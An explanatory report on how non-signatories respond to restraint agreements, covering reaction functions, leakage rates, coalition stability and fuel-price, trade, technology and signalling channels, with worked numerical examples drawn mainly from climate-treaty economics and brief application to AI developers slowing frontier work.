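# How outsiders respond to a restraint agreement: reaction functions and leakage in coalition models, with an application to AI developers

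## Outsiders, reaction functions and leakage: the basic ideas

When a group of countries or firms agrees to do less of something that harms everyone, those that have not signed can carry on as before, do more of it, or hold back too. Economists have studied that choice most closely for pollution treaties such as the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, counts 38 industrialised countries that originally accepted ceilings on their greenhouse gas emissions under the protocol, which aimed to cut those emissions by 5.2% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The United States withdrew in 2001. Most of the world's roughly 200 countries, all of which emit these gases, never had a ceiling.

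Before the treaty, a country without a ceiling chose how much coal and oil to burn by weighing the value of the energy against the price of fuel and the damage it expected from a warmer climate. The treaty changes that calculation in two ways. The country can now expect a little less climate damage, so its government feels less pressure to cut. And if the treaty countries buy less oil, oil becomes cheaper. Finus gives both as reasons why such a country may burn more. Other considerations can have the opposite effect, so it may end up burning less.

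A *restraint agreement* is an agreement whose members each do less of something that harms or endangers everyone. A *member* is a party that has joined the agreement, and an *outsider* is a party that has not joined and decides for itself how much of the activity to do. Climate economists usually call them "signatories" and "non-signatories". *Output* is the amount of the harmful activity, and *restraint* is how far a party keeps its output below what it would otherwise have been.

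The same question arises if some AI developers agree to slow their work at the frontier. Compared with a case where outside developers don't react, the members would gain less safety if outsiders sped up in response and more if they slowed down too.

### Reaction functions

A *reaction function* gives a party's best choice for every choice the others might make. For example, an outsider might do best by emitting 50 units if the members emit 100, 54 if they emit 90, and 58 if they emit 80. On a graph with the members' emissions on the horizontal axis and the outsider's on the vertical axis, these three points lie on a straight line that falls by 0.4 units for each additional unit the members emit.

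When an outsider's best reply to more restraint by others is to restrain itself less, as in the list above, its reaction function slopes down and the choices are called *strategic substitutes*. When its best reply is to restrain itself more, the reaction function slopes up and the choices are called *strategic complements*.

Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer (1983) coined the two terms for competing firms in *Multimarket Oligopoly*, a working paper published in a journal in 1985. Suppose one firm plays more aggressively, by lowering its price or producing more. The firms' choices are complements if this raises the extra profit a rival would earn from being slightly more aggressive too, and substitutes if it lowers that extra profit. Bulow and colleagues show that either case can arise whether firms compete on quantity or on price, depending on the shape of demand. The direction of outsiders'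 response to a restraint agreement therefore depends on their own gains and losses, and knowing whether the agreement limits emissions, computing power or something else is not enough to predict it.

Some papers model emissions and others model emission cuts, but the slope of the reaction function has the same sign in both. Suppose the members cut emissions by 10 units and the outsiders raise theirs by 4. Measured in emissions, the members' change is −10 and the outsiders' is +4, a ratio of −0.4. Measured in cuts, the changes are +10 and −4, and the ratio is still −0.4 because both signs flip. Finus, Furini and Rohrer, in *The Efficacy of International Environmental Agreements when Adaptation Matters*, describe the two framings as dual problems.

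Mixing output and restraint can make substitutes look like complements. In the example, the members' restraint rises by 10 and the outsiders' output rises by 4, so plotting one against the other gives an upward slope even though the choices are substitutes. This mistake is easy to make because people naturally talk about "their cut" and "our emissions".

### The leakage rate

The *leakage rate* is the rise in outsiders' output divided by the members' cut. The United Nations climate panel, IPCC (2007), defines carbon leakage as this ratio. In the example, the members cut 10 units and outsiders add 4, so the leakage rate is 40% and total output falls by 6 units.

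If the outsiders instead respond to the same cut of 10 by cutting 2 units themselves, total output falls by 12 and the leakage rate is −20%. This is *negative leakage*, a fall in outsiders' output in response to the members' cut. Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, call it "anti-leakage or matching". In both cases, the fall in total output equals the members' cut multiplied by one minus the leakage rate. At a leakage rate of 100%, the members' cut leaves total output unchanged, and at higher rates total output rises.

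Theoretical models produce responses of either sign. In Hoel's (1991) *Global environmental problems*, one country's unilateral cut leads the others to restrain themselves less. In Brandt (2013), by contrast, the other countries cut more because a credible unilateral cut signals that the damage from pollution is high.

The leakage rate describes the response of outsiders as a group, which is not the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose the members cut output by 10 units, and each of six identical outsiders raises its output by 0.1 units for every unit by which the combined output of all other parties falls. Each outsider then responds to the members' cut minus the other five outsiders' increases. If each adds *x*, then *x* = 0.1 × (10 − 5*x*), so *x* = 2/3. Together the outsiders add 4 units, and the leakage rate is 40%. Multiplying 0.1 by six would give 60%, because it ignores how the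 outsiders respond to each other. With straight-line reaction functions, the leakage rate is the slope of the group's reaction function with the sign reversed, so anyone who starts from a single outsider's slope has to convert it to the group's slope first.

Both halves of the ratio also need a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the agreement. The IPCC's 2014 definition, which appears in the glossary entry *leakage effect* from IPBES, the intergovernmental panel on biodiversity, measures the reduction "relative to a baseline". Suppose the outsiders' output was going to grow from 100 to 110 in any case, and with the agreement in force it reaches 114. The leakage is 4 units, and the other 10 are ordinary growth. If output had reached only 108, leakage would have been negative even though output rose.

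The members' side is at least as easy to get wrong. According to Finus, the few empirical studies suggest that the cuts under the Kyoto, Montreal and Helsinki protocols (the last two covered ozone-depleting chemicals and sulphur) were close to what the countries would have made anyway out of self-interest. Suppose members announce a cut of 10 but would have made 5 of it anyway, and outsiders add 2 in response. Dividing 2 by 10 gives a leakage rate of 20%, but the agreement caused only 5 of the cut, so the true rate is 2 divided by 5, or 40%.

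### The two-stage coalition game

So far the membership has been fixed. Economists use a two-stage game to study which agreements could form. Bayramoglu and colleagues trace this game to work on business cartels by d'Aspremont and colleagues in 1983.

In the first stage, each party decides whether to join. In the second stage, the members jointly choose their restraint to maximise the sum of their payoffs, while each outsider chooses its restraint to maximise its own. Suppose the parties are identical and five of them join. Each member restrains until the cost of the last unit equals that unit's benefit to all five members, which is five times the benefit to one party. An outsider stops when the cost of the last unit equals its own benefit from it.

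The analyst solves the game backwards. For each possible group of members, work out what everyone would do in the second stage and what payoff each party would get. Then return to the first stage and ask whether the parties, foreseeing those payoffs, would have chosen that membership. A *stable agreement* is one that passes two tests:

- No member gains by leaving. What a member gets now must be at least what it would get as an outsider to an agreement with one member fewer.
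- No outsider gains by joining. What an outsider gets now must be at least what it would get as a member of an agreement with one member more.

Suppose each member of a five-party agreement gets a payoff of 20 and each outsider gets 26. If a member left, the remaining four would hold back less and the leaver would get 19, so no member leaves. If an outsider joined, it would get 24 as one of six members, so no outsider joins. The agreement is stable even though every outsider does better than every member.

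Whether a member gains by leaving depends on its payoff after the others have adjusted to its departure. The common mistake is to compare 20 with 26 instead and conclude that the agreement must collapse. When all parties choose at the same time, outsiders in this kind of model always do better than members of the same agreement, because they enjoy the same benefits and bear lower costs. The comparison would therefore imply that every agreement short of universal membership must collapse.

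The game rests on simplifying assumptions. The usual version has only one agreement, and anyone may join it. Bayramoglu and colleagues defend open membership by noting that all the international environmental treaties they know of allow it. No world authority exists to force anyone to join. More questionably, models of this type assume that members keep their promises. Finus points out that the models therefore understate the problems of real treaties, because some members sign and then cheat.

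### Who moves first

The second stage has two versions. Under *simultaneous moves* (the Nash-Cournot scenario in the literature), members and outsiders choose at the same time. Under *member leadership* (the Stackelberg scenario), members choose first, foreseeing the outsiders' reply. Leakage can occur in both, but only members who move first allow for it when they decide how much to restrain themselves.

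In the earlier example, a member of the five-party agreement that moves simultaneously with outsiders treats their output as given. It restrains its own output until the last unit of restraint costs five times one party's gain from a one-unit fall in the total. A member that leads knows that with 40% leakage each unit of restraint lowers the total by only 0.6, so it stops when the last unit costs three times that gain (five times 0.6). With leakage of minus 20%, each unit lowers the total by 1.2, so it continues until the last unit costs six times the gain. Leadership therefore makes the members of a given agreement restrain less when outsiders offset their restraint and more when outsiders follow it. Finus and colleagues show that the order of moves also affects how many parties join, in opposite directions for substitutes and complements.

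Which version fits a real case is an empirical question. Members can lead only if outsiders observe what they have done and believe they will stick to it. If members can quietly revise a pledge a month later, the pledge is closer to a simultaneous move, even if they announced it first. Finus (2004) warns in *Modesty pays* that the leadership assumption is "not innocuous".

### Free riding, leakage and refusing to join

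Much of the writing on this subject conflates free riding, leakage and refusing to join. *Free riding* here means benefiting from others' restraint without contributing to it. *Leakage* means that outsiders do more of the restricted activity because of that restraint. *Refusing to join* is a membership decision made in the first stage of the game.

Authors define these terms differently. Finus's glossary uses "free riding" for staying out of a treaty or for breaking its terms. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, use "free rider effect" for the extra pollution that a country allows itself because others have made the environment cleaner, and "carbon leakage" for extra pollution caused by changed world prices. Both count as leakage in this report. These definitions affect what a borrowed estimate covers. Copeland and Taylor mention a commonly cited estimate that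 carbon leakage would offset 25% of the industrialised countries' cuts, and on their definition that figure excludes the free rider effect.

Free riding, refusing to join and leakage also don't always occur together in practice. An outsider that carries on as before is free riding and has refused to join, but it causes no leakage. An outsider that cuts its output by 2 units has also refused to join, but its response makes the agreement more effective. Leakage can even occur without free riding. Finus mentions studies in which Russia gains from global warming because land now too poor to farm becomes usable. Such a country gets no climate benefit from other countries' restraint, so it is not free riding, but it would still burn more oil if the members' lower demand made oil cheaper.

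A member that signs and then exceeds its limit is free riding from inside the agreement. Leakage includes only what outsiders do, so the member's excess counts as a smaller cut by members. Adding it to the outsiders' increase as well would count the same tonnes twice.

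## Deriving an outsider's response from its costs and benefits

How strongly outsiders react to an agreement depends on what restraint is worth to them and what it costs them. In 1991, Hoel turned this into a short calculation to find out whether an environmental group should press its government to cut emissions when other countries have promised nothing. *Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) restates the model and reports Hoel's conclusion that such pressure may not make much sense.

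### One outsider's best reply

Suppose a country restrains its emissions by an amount *q*, and all countries together restrain theirs by *Q*. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so the country's benefit, B(Q), depends on total restraint. The country bears only the cost of its own restraint, C(q), and it chooses *q* to maximize B(Q) − C(q).

Hoel's results depend on the shapes of these two curves. The benefit curve is *concave*, meaning each further unit of total restraint is worth less than the one before. The cost curve is *convex*, meaning each further unit of a country's own restraint costs more, because the country uses its cheapest measures first.

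The country takes the others' restraint as given and keeps adding its own until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in:

B'(Q) = C'(q)

Here B' is the benefit to the country of one more unit of total restraint, and C' is the cost to the country of one more unit of its own restraint. Economists call this equation the first-order condition. It leaves out the gains to other countries, so every country restrains too little.

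Now suppose the others restrain by one more unit. *Q* rises, so B' falls, and the country's last unit is no longer worth what it costs. The country cuts back, and as it does so its marginal cost falls and B' recovers, until the two are equal again. To find where that happens, write dX for the change in the others' restraint and dq for the country's own change. The marginal benefit changes by B'' × (dX + dq), where B'' is the rate at which B' changes as *Q* rises. The marginal cost changes by C'' × dq. Setting these equal and rearranging gives the slope of the reaction function:

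dq/dX = B'' / (C'' − B'')

When benefits are concave and costs are convex, B'' is negative and C'' is positive. The numerator is therefore negative, and the denominator is positive and larger in absolute value, so the slope lies between −1 and 0.

The slope of the outside country's reaction function can't reach −1. If the country fully offset an increase in others' restraint, total restraint would stay the same, and so would the country's marginal benefit. But because the country would be restraining less, its marginal cost would be lower. It would then want to restrain more, so full offsetting can't be its best reply.

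The formula is easier to use with positive numbers, so let *g* be the curvature of benefits (−B'') and *c* the curvature of costs (C''). The slope is then −g/(c + g), and a single outsider's leakage rate is g/(c + g).

### Why one country would go further

Before the unilateral cut, every country restrains until B' = C'. A country that restrained more would lose by it and would want to reverse the cut. Hoel therefore gives one country an extra benefit, *h*, per unit of restraint, to represent motives that B and C leave out, such as a wish to set a good example. That country now restrains until B' + h = C'. This is its best choice given *h*, so it has no reason to reverse the cut.

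Hoel stresses that the country does not choose *h*. If a government could pick *h* to maximise B − C, knowing how the others would respond, it would not pick a positive number. Brandt regards this as a weakness, since the model does not explain where *h* comes from. An analyst can use Hoel's model to work out what follows from a unilateral cut, but the model gives no reason to expect one.

Hoel's first result follows from the slope. When countries make no agreement afterwards, total emissions fall, but by less than the unilateral cut.

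### Ten parties

Suppose each of ten identical parties gets a benefit B(Q) = Q − Q²/2 from total restraint Q and bears a cost C(q) = 2q² for its own restraint q. Each party's marginal benefit is then 1 − Q and its marginal cost is 4q, so the curvatures are g = 1 for benefits and c = 4 for costs.

With no agreement, each party chooses q so that 1 − Q = 4q. Since Q = 10q, each restrains by 1/14, or about 0.071, and total restraint is about 0.714.

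Suppose one party adds 0.13 to its restraint. If only one of the other nine could react, it would withdraw g/(c + g) = 1/5 of the added amount, or 0.026. But all nine react, both to the added restraint and to each other's withdrawals. If each withdraws *r*, each sees the others' total restraint rise by 0.13 − 8r, so r = 0.2 × (0.13 − 8r), which gives r = 0.01. Together the nine withdraw 0.09, so the leakage rate is 9/13, or about 69%, and total restraint rises by only 0.04.

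The party that acted alone needs an *h* of 0.56 to add 0.13, and its payoff, measured as B − C without the *h*, falls from 0.449 to 0.389. The payoff of each of the other nine rises from 0.449 to 0.462. The ten parties gain as a group, since nine gains of 0.013 outweigh a loss of 0.060, but a government that cared only about its own B − C would not have made this cut.

The usual mistake is to multiply one outsider's 20% by nine, which gives 180% and would mean that the cut reduced total restraint. In this model the leakage rate is always below 100%, so a higher figure must be an error.

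### The formula for many outsiders

Each outsider keeps its marginal cost equal to its marginal benefit, so c × dq = −g × dQ. Adding this up over *k* identical outsiders, their combined restraint changes by −(kg/c) × dQ. The change in the total, dQ, is itself the members' change plus the outsiders' change. Substituting that in gives the slope of the whole group's reaction function:

−kg / (c + kg)

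The table applies this to the ten parties as membership of an agreement changes. It shows the leakage rate for an extra unit of restraint by the members and the figure that the mistaken multiplication would give.

| Members | Outsiders | Leakage rate | One outsider's 20% multiplied by the number of outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 3 | 43% | 60% |
| 5 | 5 | 56% | 100% |
| 3 | 7 | 64% | 140% |
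| 1 | 9 | 69% | 180% |

Real outsiders usually differ, so the leakage rate depends on the sum of their individual g/c ratios. If that sum is *S*, the leakage rate is S/(1 + S). For example, if one outsider has a ratio of 1 and two others have ratios of 0.25 each, *S* is 1.5 and the leakage rate is 60%. The first outsider accounts for two thirds of the offset, so an analyst with limited time should study that one most carefully.

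The number of outsiders in the table can be a misleading guide to leakage, because each one brings its own stake in the outcome. Suppose instead that one outsider with g = 1 and c = 4 splits into two equal halves. Each half bears half the harm, so its *g* is 0.5. Each also has half as many low-cost measures to use, so its marginal cost rises twice as fast and its *c* is 8. The two *g*/*c* ratios add up to 0.125. Leakage falls from 20% to 11% even though there are more outsiders, because each has less reason to respond.

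### What makes the response large or small

An outsider's leakage rate depends only on the ratio of *g* to *c*, which an analyst can estimate by asking two questions. If total restraint rose by one unit, how much less would the outsider gain from the next unit? If the outsider's own restraint rose by one unit, how much more would its next unit cost? If the answers are $0.1 million and $0.9 million, the leakage rate for that outsider alone is 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1), or 10%.

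The response is large when marginal costs rise slowly. When they rise steeply, the outsider has to cut back only a little before its marginal cost falls to the lower marginal benefit. With nine outsiders and g = 1, a *c* of 1 gives leakage of 90%, and a *c* of 36 gives 20%. Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, in *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation*, derive the same formula for one outsider and credit the effect to Hoel. They then write that a high cost parameter increases free riding, because the outsider saves more when it cuts back, but their formula implies that it reduces free riding.

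In the payoff that Schwerhoff and colleagues use, one parameter sets how much the first unit of total restraint is worth, and another sets how fast that value declines as restraint increases. Only the second affects the slope of the outsider's reaction function. An outsider that cares a great deal about the harm can therefore hardly respond at all, provided that each additional unit of restraint is worth about as much as the last.

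In the extreme case, every unit of total restraint is worth the same, so benefits are linear and *g* is zero. Andersson (1990), in *Government Failure*, assumes this. Each country in his model cleans up until its marginal cost equals a fixed number, whatever the other country does. In the ten-party example, suppose each unit of total restraint were worth a constant 2/7 to every party. All ten would start from the same 1/14 as before, but if one party added 0.13, the others would not react, and total restraint would rise by the full 0.13. Outsiders' current level of restraint therefore isn't enough to predict their response, because the same level is consistent with very different responses.

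If benefits were convex, so that each unit was worth more than the one before, B'' would be positive. If C'' were larger than B'', the slope would also be positive, and outsiders would respond to the cut by restraining themselves more. Benefits could be convex if restraint were of little use until nearly everyone had joined in.

The restraint that outsiders can withdraw is also limited. Brandt rules out emissions above the level a country would choose if it had no environmental concern, so restraint can't fall below zero. The nine outsiders in the example therefore can't withdraw more than the 0.64 they provide between them. An outsider that does nothing about the harm has zero leakage through this channel, so it is worth checking whether the outsider currently holds back at all because of the harm before estimating any curvature.

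The formulas are exact for the ten parties because *g* and *c* are constant in that example. With other curves, they hold only for small changes. Schwerhoff and colleagues note that their straight-line approximation works well when the leader's cut is small relative to emissions in the rest of the world. For a large cut, solving the first-order conditions again at the new level is safer.

### When negotiations follow

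Hoel's second result is that total emissions can be higher if a country acts unilaterally before negotiations than if it waits. Andersson uses a numerical example to make a different point, but it also shows how this can happen. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to clean up. Cleaning up costs a country 1.4 and brings both countries a benefit of 1.2 each. Neither will clean up alone, because it would lose 0.2. If they can sign a binding agreement, both clean up and each gains 1.0.

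Now suppose A cleans up before the talks begin and will not reverse this whatever happens. B then gets 1.2 by doing nothing and would get 1.0 by signing an agreement and cleaning up too, so it refuses. Only one country cleans up, whereas both would have if A had waited. If there had been no prospect of an agreement, the same action by A would have raised the number of countries cleaning up from zero to one.

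In Hoel's model, countries can restrain themselves by degrees, and each compares a proposed deal with what it would get if the talks failed. If one country is committed to deep cuts regardless, failure is less painful for the others, so they offer less. The committed country's own payoff from failure, measured by B − C, is lower, so it will accept a deal that requires more of it. Total emissions rise if the others' offers shrink by more than its contribution grows. This is most likely when the committed country has used up its cheap measures and can add little more.

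The argument depends on three conditions. The early cut has to stay in place if the talks fail, since otherwise the country could still trade it for something. An agreement has to have been a real possibility without the early cut. Payments between countries also have to be limited. Without such a limit, A in Andersson's example could pay B 0.2 to clean up as well, and both countries would clean up after all, although A would end with 0.8 instead of 1.0.

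Endres and Finus, in *Playing a better global warming game*, similarly conclude that greener attitudes in general can lead governments to agree on weaker targets and can make the agreement less stable.

In Hoel's model without negotiations, a unilateral cut always lowers total emissions, because other countries' direct response is smaller than the cut. Total emissions can rise only in the model with negotiations, where the cut may spoil a later agreement. Readers often merge these two results. Andersson, for example, writes that in Hoel's working paper a unilateral cut may raise total emissions because other countries increase theirs as a direct consequence. Someone who claims that a unilateral cut will backfire has to identify the later negotiation it would spoil, or a channel that Hoel's model leaves out.

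### Assumptions that change the answer

Each country in the model makes one choice, whereas Sartzetakis studies countries that choose emissions and abatement (measures such as filters that reduce the pollution from a given activity) separately. Having a second way to restrain makes marginal costs rise more slowly. Suppose a country in the ten-party example could reduce its activity at a cost of 2q² and install filters at the same cost. It would split its restraint evenly between them, and *c* would fall from 4 to 2. Leakage from one such outsider would rise from 20% to 33%, and from nine it would rise from 69% to 82%. A second choice that protects the country from the harm, such as building sea walls, affects the benefit side instead. It can make extra restraint by others matter less to the country's own decision, and may even reverse the slope of its reaction function.

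The countries in Hoel's model also don't trade with each other, so an agreement affects an outsider only by changing total pollution. His formula therefore covers only what Copeland and Taylor call the free-rider effect, and leaves out responses to changed prices and incomes. An analyst who compares the formula's prediction with an observed rise in outsiders' emissions may blame free riding for an increase that cheap oil caused.

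Technology is also fixed, so a unilateral cut can't make restraint cheaper for anyone else. Golombek and Hoel (2004) drop this assumption in *Unilateral emission reductions when there are cross-country technology spillovers*.

Finally, the derivation assumes that every country knows its own costs and benefits and those of the others. If outsiders are unsure how costly restraint is, they can learn from a cut by a better-informed country, and this can shift their whole reaction function. Brandt's signalling argument is based on this effect. The slope formula describes movement along a fixed reaction function, so using it to predict outsiders' behaviour assumes that they learn nothing new from the cut about their own costs or about the harm.

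## Adding prices, incomes, technology and information

A real agreement can change what outsiders pay for fuel, what they earn from exports, which technologies they can use and what they believe about costs. Hoel's model leaves out these changes, which shift an outsider's reaction function. Some of them affect even outsiders that give no weight to the harm.

### Cheaper fuel

When members burn less fuel, some goes unsold at the old price, so the price falls. Producers then extract less and outsiders burn more, until the two changes together equal the members' cut. The leakage rate is the share of that cut that outsiders burn.

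*Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy* (Harstad, 2012) calculates this share for outsiders that ignore the harm and take the fuel price as given. Suppose a $1 fall in the price makes outsiders burn *d* more units and extract *s* fewer. If members burn one unit less but extract the same amount, the price falls by 1/(s + d) dollars and the leakage rate is d/(s + d).

For example, suppose *d* is 1, *s* is 3, and members burn 8 fewer units. The price falls by $2, outsiders burn 2 more units and extract 6 fewer, and the leakage rate is 25%. If *d* were 3 and *s* were 1, outsiders would burn 6 more units and the rate would be 75%. The channel is therefore strong when outsiders can easily use more fuel and producers keep pumping at almost any price.

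Members can also restrict their own extraction, which raises the price and leads outsiders to extract more. With *d* = 1 and *s* = 3, if members extract 8 fewer units, outsiders extract 6 more, so leakage measured in extraction is 75%. In Harstad's model the two rates always add up to 100%, so members should rely more on cutting extraction when *s* is small relative to *d*. This comparison holds only if the fuels are equally dirty. If members own natural gas and outsiders would replace it with coal, members may do best to subsidise their own extraction.

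Leakage can begin before members make their cut. If fuel owners expect members to buy less in ten years, they expect a lower price then and have a reason to sell more now. Sinn named this effect the green paradox. An analyst who uses the year before the cut as the baseline will miss it, because outsiders' emissions will already have risen.

Cheaper fuel raises an outsider's emissions if its government taxes emissions, because users pay the lower fuel price plus the same tax. If the government instead sets a binding cap, permits become more expensive and emissions stay at the cap. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements and Trade* (Eichner and Pethig, 2014) compares the two instruments in a model of *n* identical countries that trade fuel. Caps are always strategic substitutes in this model, for the same reason as in Hoel's.

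Taxes can be complements. When other countries raise their taxes, a country burns a larger share of the world's fuel and starts to import it, so it gains from using a higher tax of its own to push the fuel price down. This motive outweighs the reduced damage if

α(α + b) > n²bδ

Here α is how fast the marginal cost of extracting fuel rises, b is how fast the marginal value of burning it falls, and δ is how fast marginal damage rises with total emissions.

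However, an outsider can raise its tax and still emit more. With ten countries, α = b = 1 and δ = 0.01, the condition holds. If the other countries' taxes rise by $1 in total, the outsider raises its own by about a quarter of a cent, but the fuel price falls by five cents, so fuel still becomes cheaper for its users. Eichner and Pethig prove that outsiders emit more when a coalition exists than when none does, even if taxes are complements. A finding that tax rates are complements is therefore not evidence of negative leakage.

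### Buying the deposits

Harstad's remedy is for members to buy the right to exploit fuel deposits in outside countries and leave the fuel in the ground. They should buy the deposits that are only just worth exploiting.

Suppose fuel sells for $50 a unit and each unit burned does $20 of harm to members. A foreign deposit that costs $45 a unit to extract earns its owner a profit of $5 a unit. Members gain $20 a unit if the fuel stays in the ground, so both sides benefit if members buy the deposit at any price between $5 and $20 a unit. A deposit that costs $20 a unit to extract earns its owner $30 a unit, which is more than members would gain by conserving it, so they don't buy it.

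Now suppose members buy every foreign deposit with an extraction cost between $30 and $50. Outsiders keep the cheaper deposits, which they exploit anyway, and the more expensive ones, which they leave alone at any price below $50. Their extraction is therefore the same at any price between $30 and $50. Members can then restrict their own extraction and let the price rise to $50 without causing outsiders to extract more. They also do not need to cut their own demand separately, which would make fuel cheaper for outsiders.

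Harstad proves that once countries have made every trade in deposits that benefits both buyer and seller, the outcome is the best one for the world. The proof assumes that only members suffer harm. If outsiders suffer too, members acting alone will conserve too little because they ignore the harm to outsiders. Shared ownership of deposits can solve this, but if several countries have to buy at once and cannot coordinate, each may find it too expensive to buy alone.

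Each sale of a deposit pushes up the fuel price, so a country that imports fuel may refuse to sell even for more than the profit it would earn from the deposit. Members may also want to postpone their purchases.

The approach works best when the input has a clear owner and is easy to monitor. Harstad applies the same reasoning to tropical timber. If some buyers boycott it, the price falls and others buy more, whereas paying to keep the forest standing takes the timber off the market.

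### Production that moves abroad

Restraint also raises costs for member countries' producers of steel, cement and other energy-heavy goods. They produce less, the world price of these goods rises, factories in outside countries expand, and some firms move there. This channel matters most for goods that are cheap to ship and take a lot of energy to make.

In Hoel's model leakage stays below 100%, but relocation can push it above 100% if plants abroad are dirtier. Suppose a member's plant that emits 10 units closes, and outsiders replace 80% of its production in plants that emit 50% more per tonne of output. Outsiders' emissions rise by 12 units, so leakage is 120%. Harstad cites a simulation by Babiker in which leakage can reach 130% when firms can enter and leave the market.

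The usual defence against leakage is a tax on imports from outsiders. Harstad warns that members also have a selfish reason to impose one, since it can lower the price they pay for imports, and that such taxes may start a trade war.

### Incomes and the outside government's response

The rise in the price of energy-heavy goods also changes outsiders' incomes, which may lead their governments to tighten environmental policy. Copeland and Taylor model this response for a country too small to affect world prices. The country can make a dirty good and a clean good, and its government decides how many pollution permits to issue.

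Copeland and Taylor find that without trade, emissions are strategic substitutes, as in Hoel's model, provided that people want a cleaner environment as they get richer. When other countries cut emissions, people get cleaner air and prefer to take part of that benefit as more goods, so their own country emits more.

With trade, restraint elsewhere also raises the price of the dirty good, and the country's response has three parts:

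- The free-rider effect is the same as without trade: at unchanged prices, the country would allow more pollution.
- The substitution effect works in two directions. Firms want to make more of the dirty good, so they bid more for permits. Consumers find goods more expensive relative to clean air, which is a reason to issue fewer permits. If the country makes the dirty good at all, the firms' side is stronger.
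- The income effect depends on what the country sells. An exporter of the dirty good gets richer, so its people want cleaner air and emissions fall. An importer gets poorer, and its emissions rise.

Emissions are strategic complements when the income effect and the consumers' side of the substitution effect together outweigh the other effects. Suppose a country makes only the dirty good, exports 60% of it and spends 40% of its income on it. If the rest of the world cuts emissions by 1% and this raises the good's price by 0.5%, firms will pay 0.5% more for a permit. Consumer prices rise by only 0.2% (40% of 0.5%), so the real gain from one more unit of pollution rises by 0.3%.

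The country's real income also rises by 0.3% (60% of 0.5%). If people's valuation of the damage rises by 1.5% for each 1% of extra income, that valuation rises by 0.45%. That is more than the 0.3% rise in the gain from polluting, so the government issues fewer permits. The free-rider effect would reverse this result if the 1% cut elsewhere lowered marginal damage by more than 0.15%.

In a country that makes both goods, firms' demand for permits responds more strongly to the price, so the income effect has to be larger to offset this response. If such a country imports the dirty good, its emissions always increase, because the income effect also raises them.

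The result depends on who cuts first. If poor countries export dirty goods and income effects are strong, a cut by rich countries makes poor countries richer, so they cut too, whereas a cut by poor countries makes rich countries poorer, so they emit more. Fuel exporters lose income when members cut, because lower demand reduces the price of fuel. An analyst therefore has to check whether an outsider mainly exports dirty goods such as steel or fuels such as oil before assigning a sign to its income effect.

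Copeland and Taylor acknowledge that the strength of these policy responses is unclear. They expect the responses to matter mainly over the long periods relevant to climate policy, during which poor countries' incomes may grow several times over. Simulations of the Kyoto Protocol cover such periods but usually hold environmental policy fixed, so they omit both free riding and any tightening of policy by richer governments.

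Copeland and Taylor use "carbon leakage" only for the production side of the substitution effect, so their measure can differ a lot from the leakage rate. Suppose members cut 100 units. Abroad, the free-rider effect adds 10 units and extra dirty production adds 25, while substitution by consumers removes 5 and the income effect removes 20. The net increase is 10 units, so the leakage rate is 10%, although carbon leakage in their sense is 25%.

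### Technology that spreads

In Golombek and Hoel's model, members that have to cut emissions spend more on research because cleaner methods become more valuable to them. Some of the resulting knowledge reaches outsiders and lowers their cost of restraint. This gives them a reason to restrain more, which works against free riding. Golombek and Hoel conclude that it is "no longer obvious" that members' cuts raise emissions elsewhere, and they identify cases in which those emissions might fall.

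In the ten-party example, leakage disappears if the outsiders' cost parameter *c* falls from 4 to 2.18, because they then restrain exactly as much as before. With *c* at 4, one party adds 0.13 to its restraint and the other nine withdraw 0.09, a leakage rate of 69%. If the added restraint also leads to a technology that lowers *c* to 3, the nine withdraw only 0.044 and leakage falls to 34%. If *c* falls to 1.5, they add 0.042 and leakage is −32%.

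In this example, leakage turns negative only when outsiders' marginal cost, at their old level of restraint, falls by more than about 45%. The extra 0.13, if nobody offset it, would lower the marginal benefit of restraint by that percentage, from 0.286 to 0.156, and outsiders restrain more only if their marginal cost falls by a larger percentage than the marginal benefit. When the marginal benefit hardly changes, even a small fall in marginal cost is enough.

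A new technology gives outsiders a reason to restrain themselves more only if it lowers the cost of the next unit of restraint. A technology that makes existing filters cheaper to maintain saves outsiders money but gives them no reason to install more. *Technology Diffusion, Abatement Cost, and Transboundary Pollution*, which models research and emission cuts together, similarly concludes that the strength of free riding depends on how much knowledge spills over and how research affects marginal costs.

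The size of the members' cut matters too. *A Good Opening*, a study of unilateral climate action, examines cuts by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. When these countries make moderate cuts, they invest in research and cleaner technology, and the spillovers reduce emissions elsewhere. With a more ambitious target, such as emissions in 2050 that are 50% below their 2005 level, the effect of cheaper fossil fuel outweighs the spillovers. A favourable result for a small cut therefore may not hold for a large one.

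Cheap fuel also weakens the technology channel. In Harstad's model, outsiders invest too little in renewable energy, and a lower fuel price gives them even less reason to invest. Members can counter this by restricting their fuel extraction, which raises the price, or by sharing their technology.

The channel disappears if members keep the new methods secret or charge so much for them that outsiders don't adopt them. If knowledge spreads, its content determines whether outsiders do more or less of the restricted activity. Knowledge that makes the activity itself cheaper would lead them to do more of it, which is the main concern with diffusion among AI developers.

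### Restraint as information

Outsiders may hold back little because they believe they would lose a lot by doing so. If another party's cut convinces them that they would lose little, they will restrain more, even without new technology. In the ten-party example, learning that *c* is 1.5 when they had assumed it was 4 would have the same effect on their restraint as a technology that lowered it from 4 to 1.5.

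Brandt asks when a cut would convince other countries that costs are low. He first considers countries whose costs are unrelated. Each country then wants to look like a high-cost one, because the others would expect it to do little and would do more themselves. To be believed, a high-cost country has to restrain even less than it would otherwise choose. The others restrain more because this country restrains less, not because it has set a good example.

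The result changes if all countries have similar costs and none of them knows whether those costs are high or low. One country pays to find out. If costs turn out to be low, it wants the others to know, because they would then restrain more. Announcing that costs are low would not convince them, because a country that had found high costs would make the same announcement.

The country therefore has to make a cut that would not be worth making if costs were high. Suppose convincing the others is worth 10 to it. A small cut beyond its preferred level would cost it 1 if costs are low and 2 if they are high. It would gain from this cut in either case, so the others learn nothing from it. A larger cut would cost it 6 if costs are low and 12 if they are high. Only a low-cost country would make the larger cut, so the others can infer that costs are low and increase their own restraint. The country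 now gains from acting alone, which also gives it the motive that was missing from Hoel's model.

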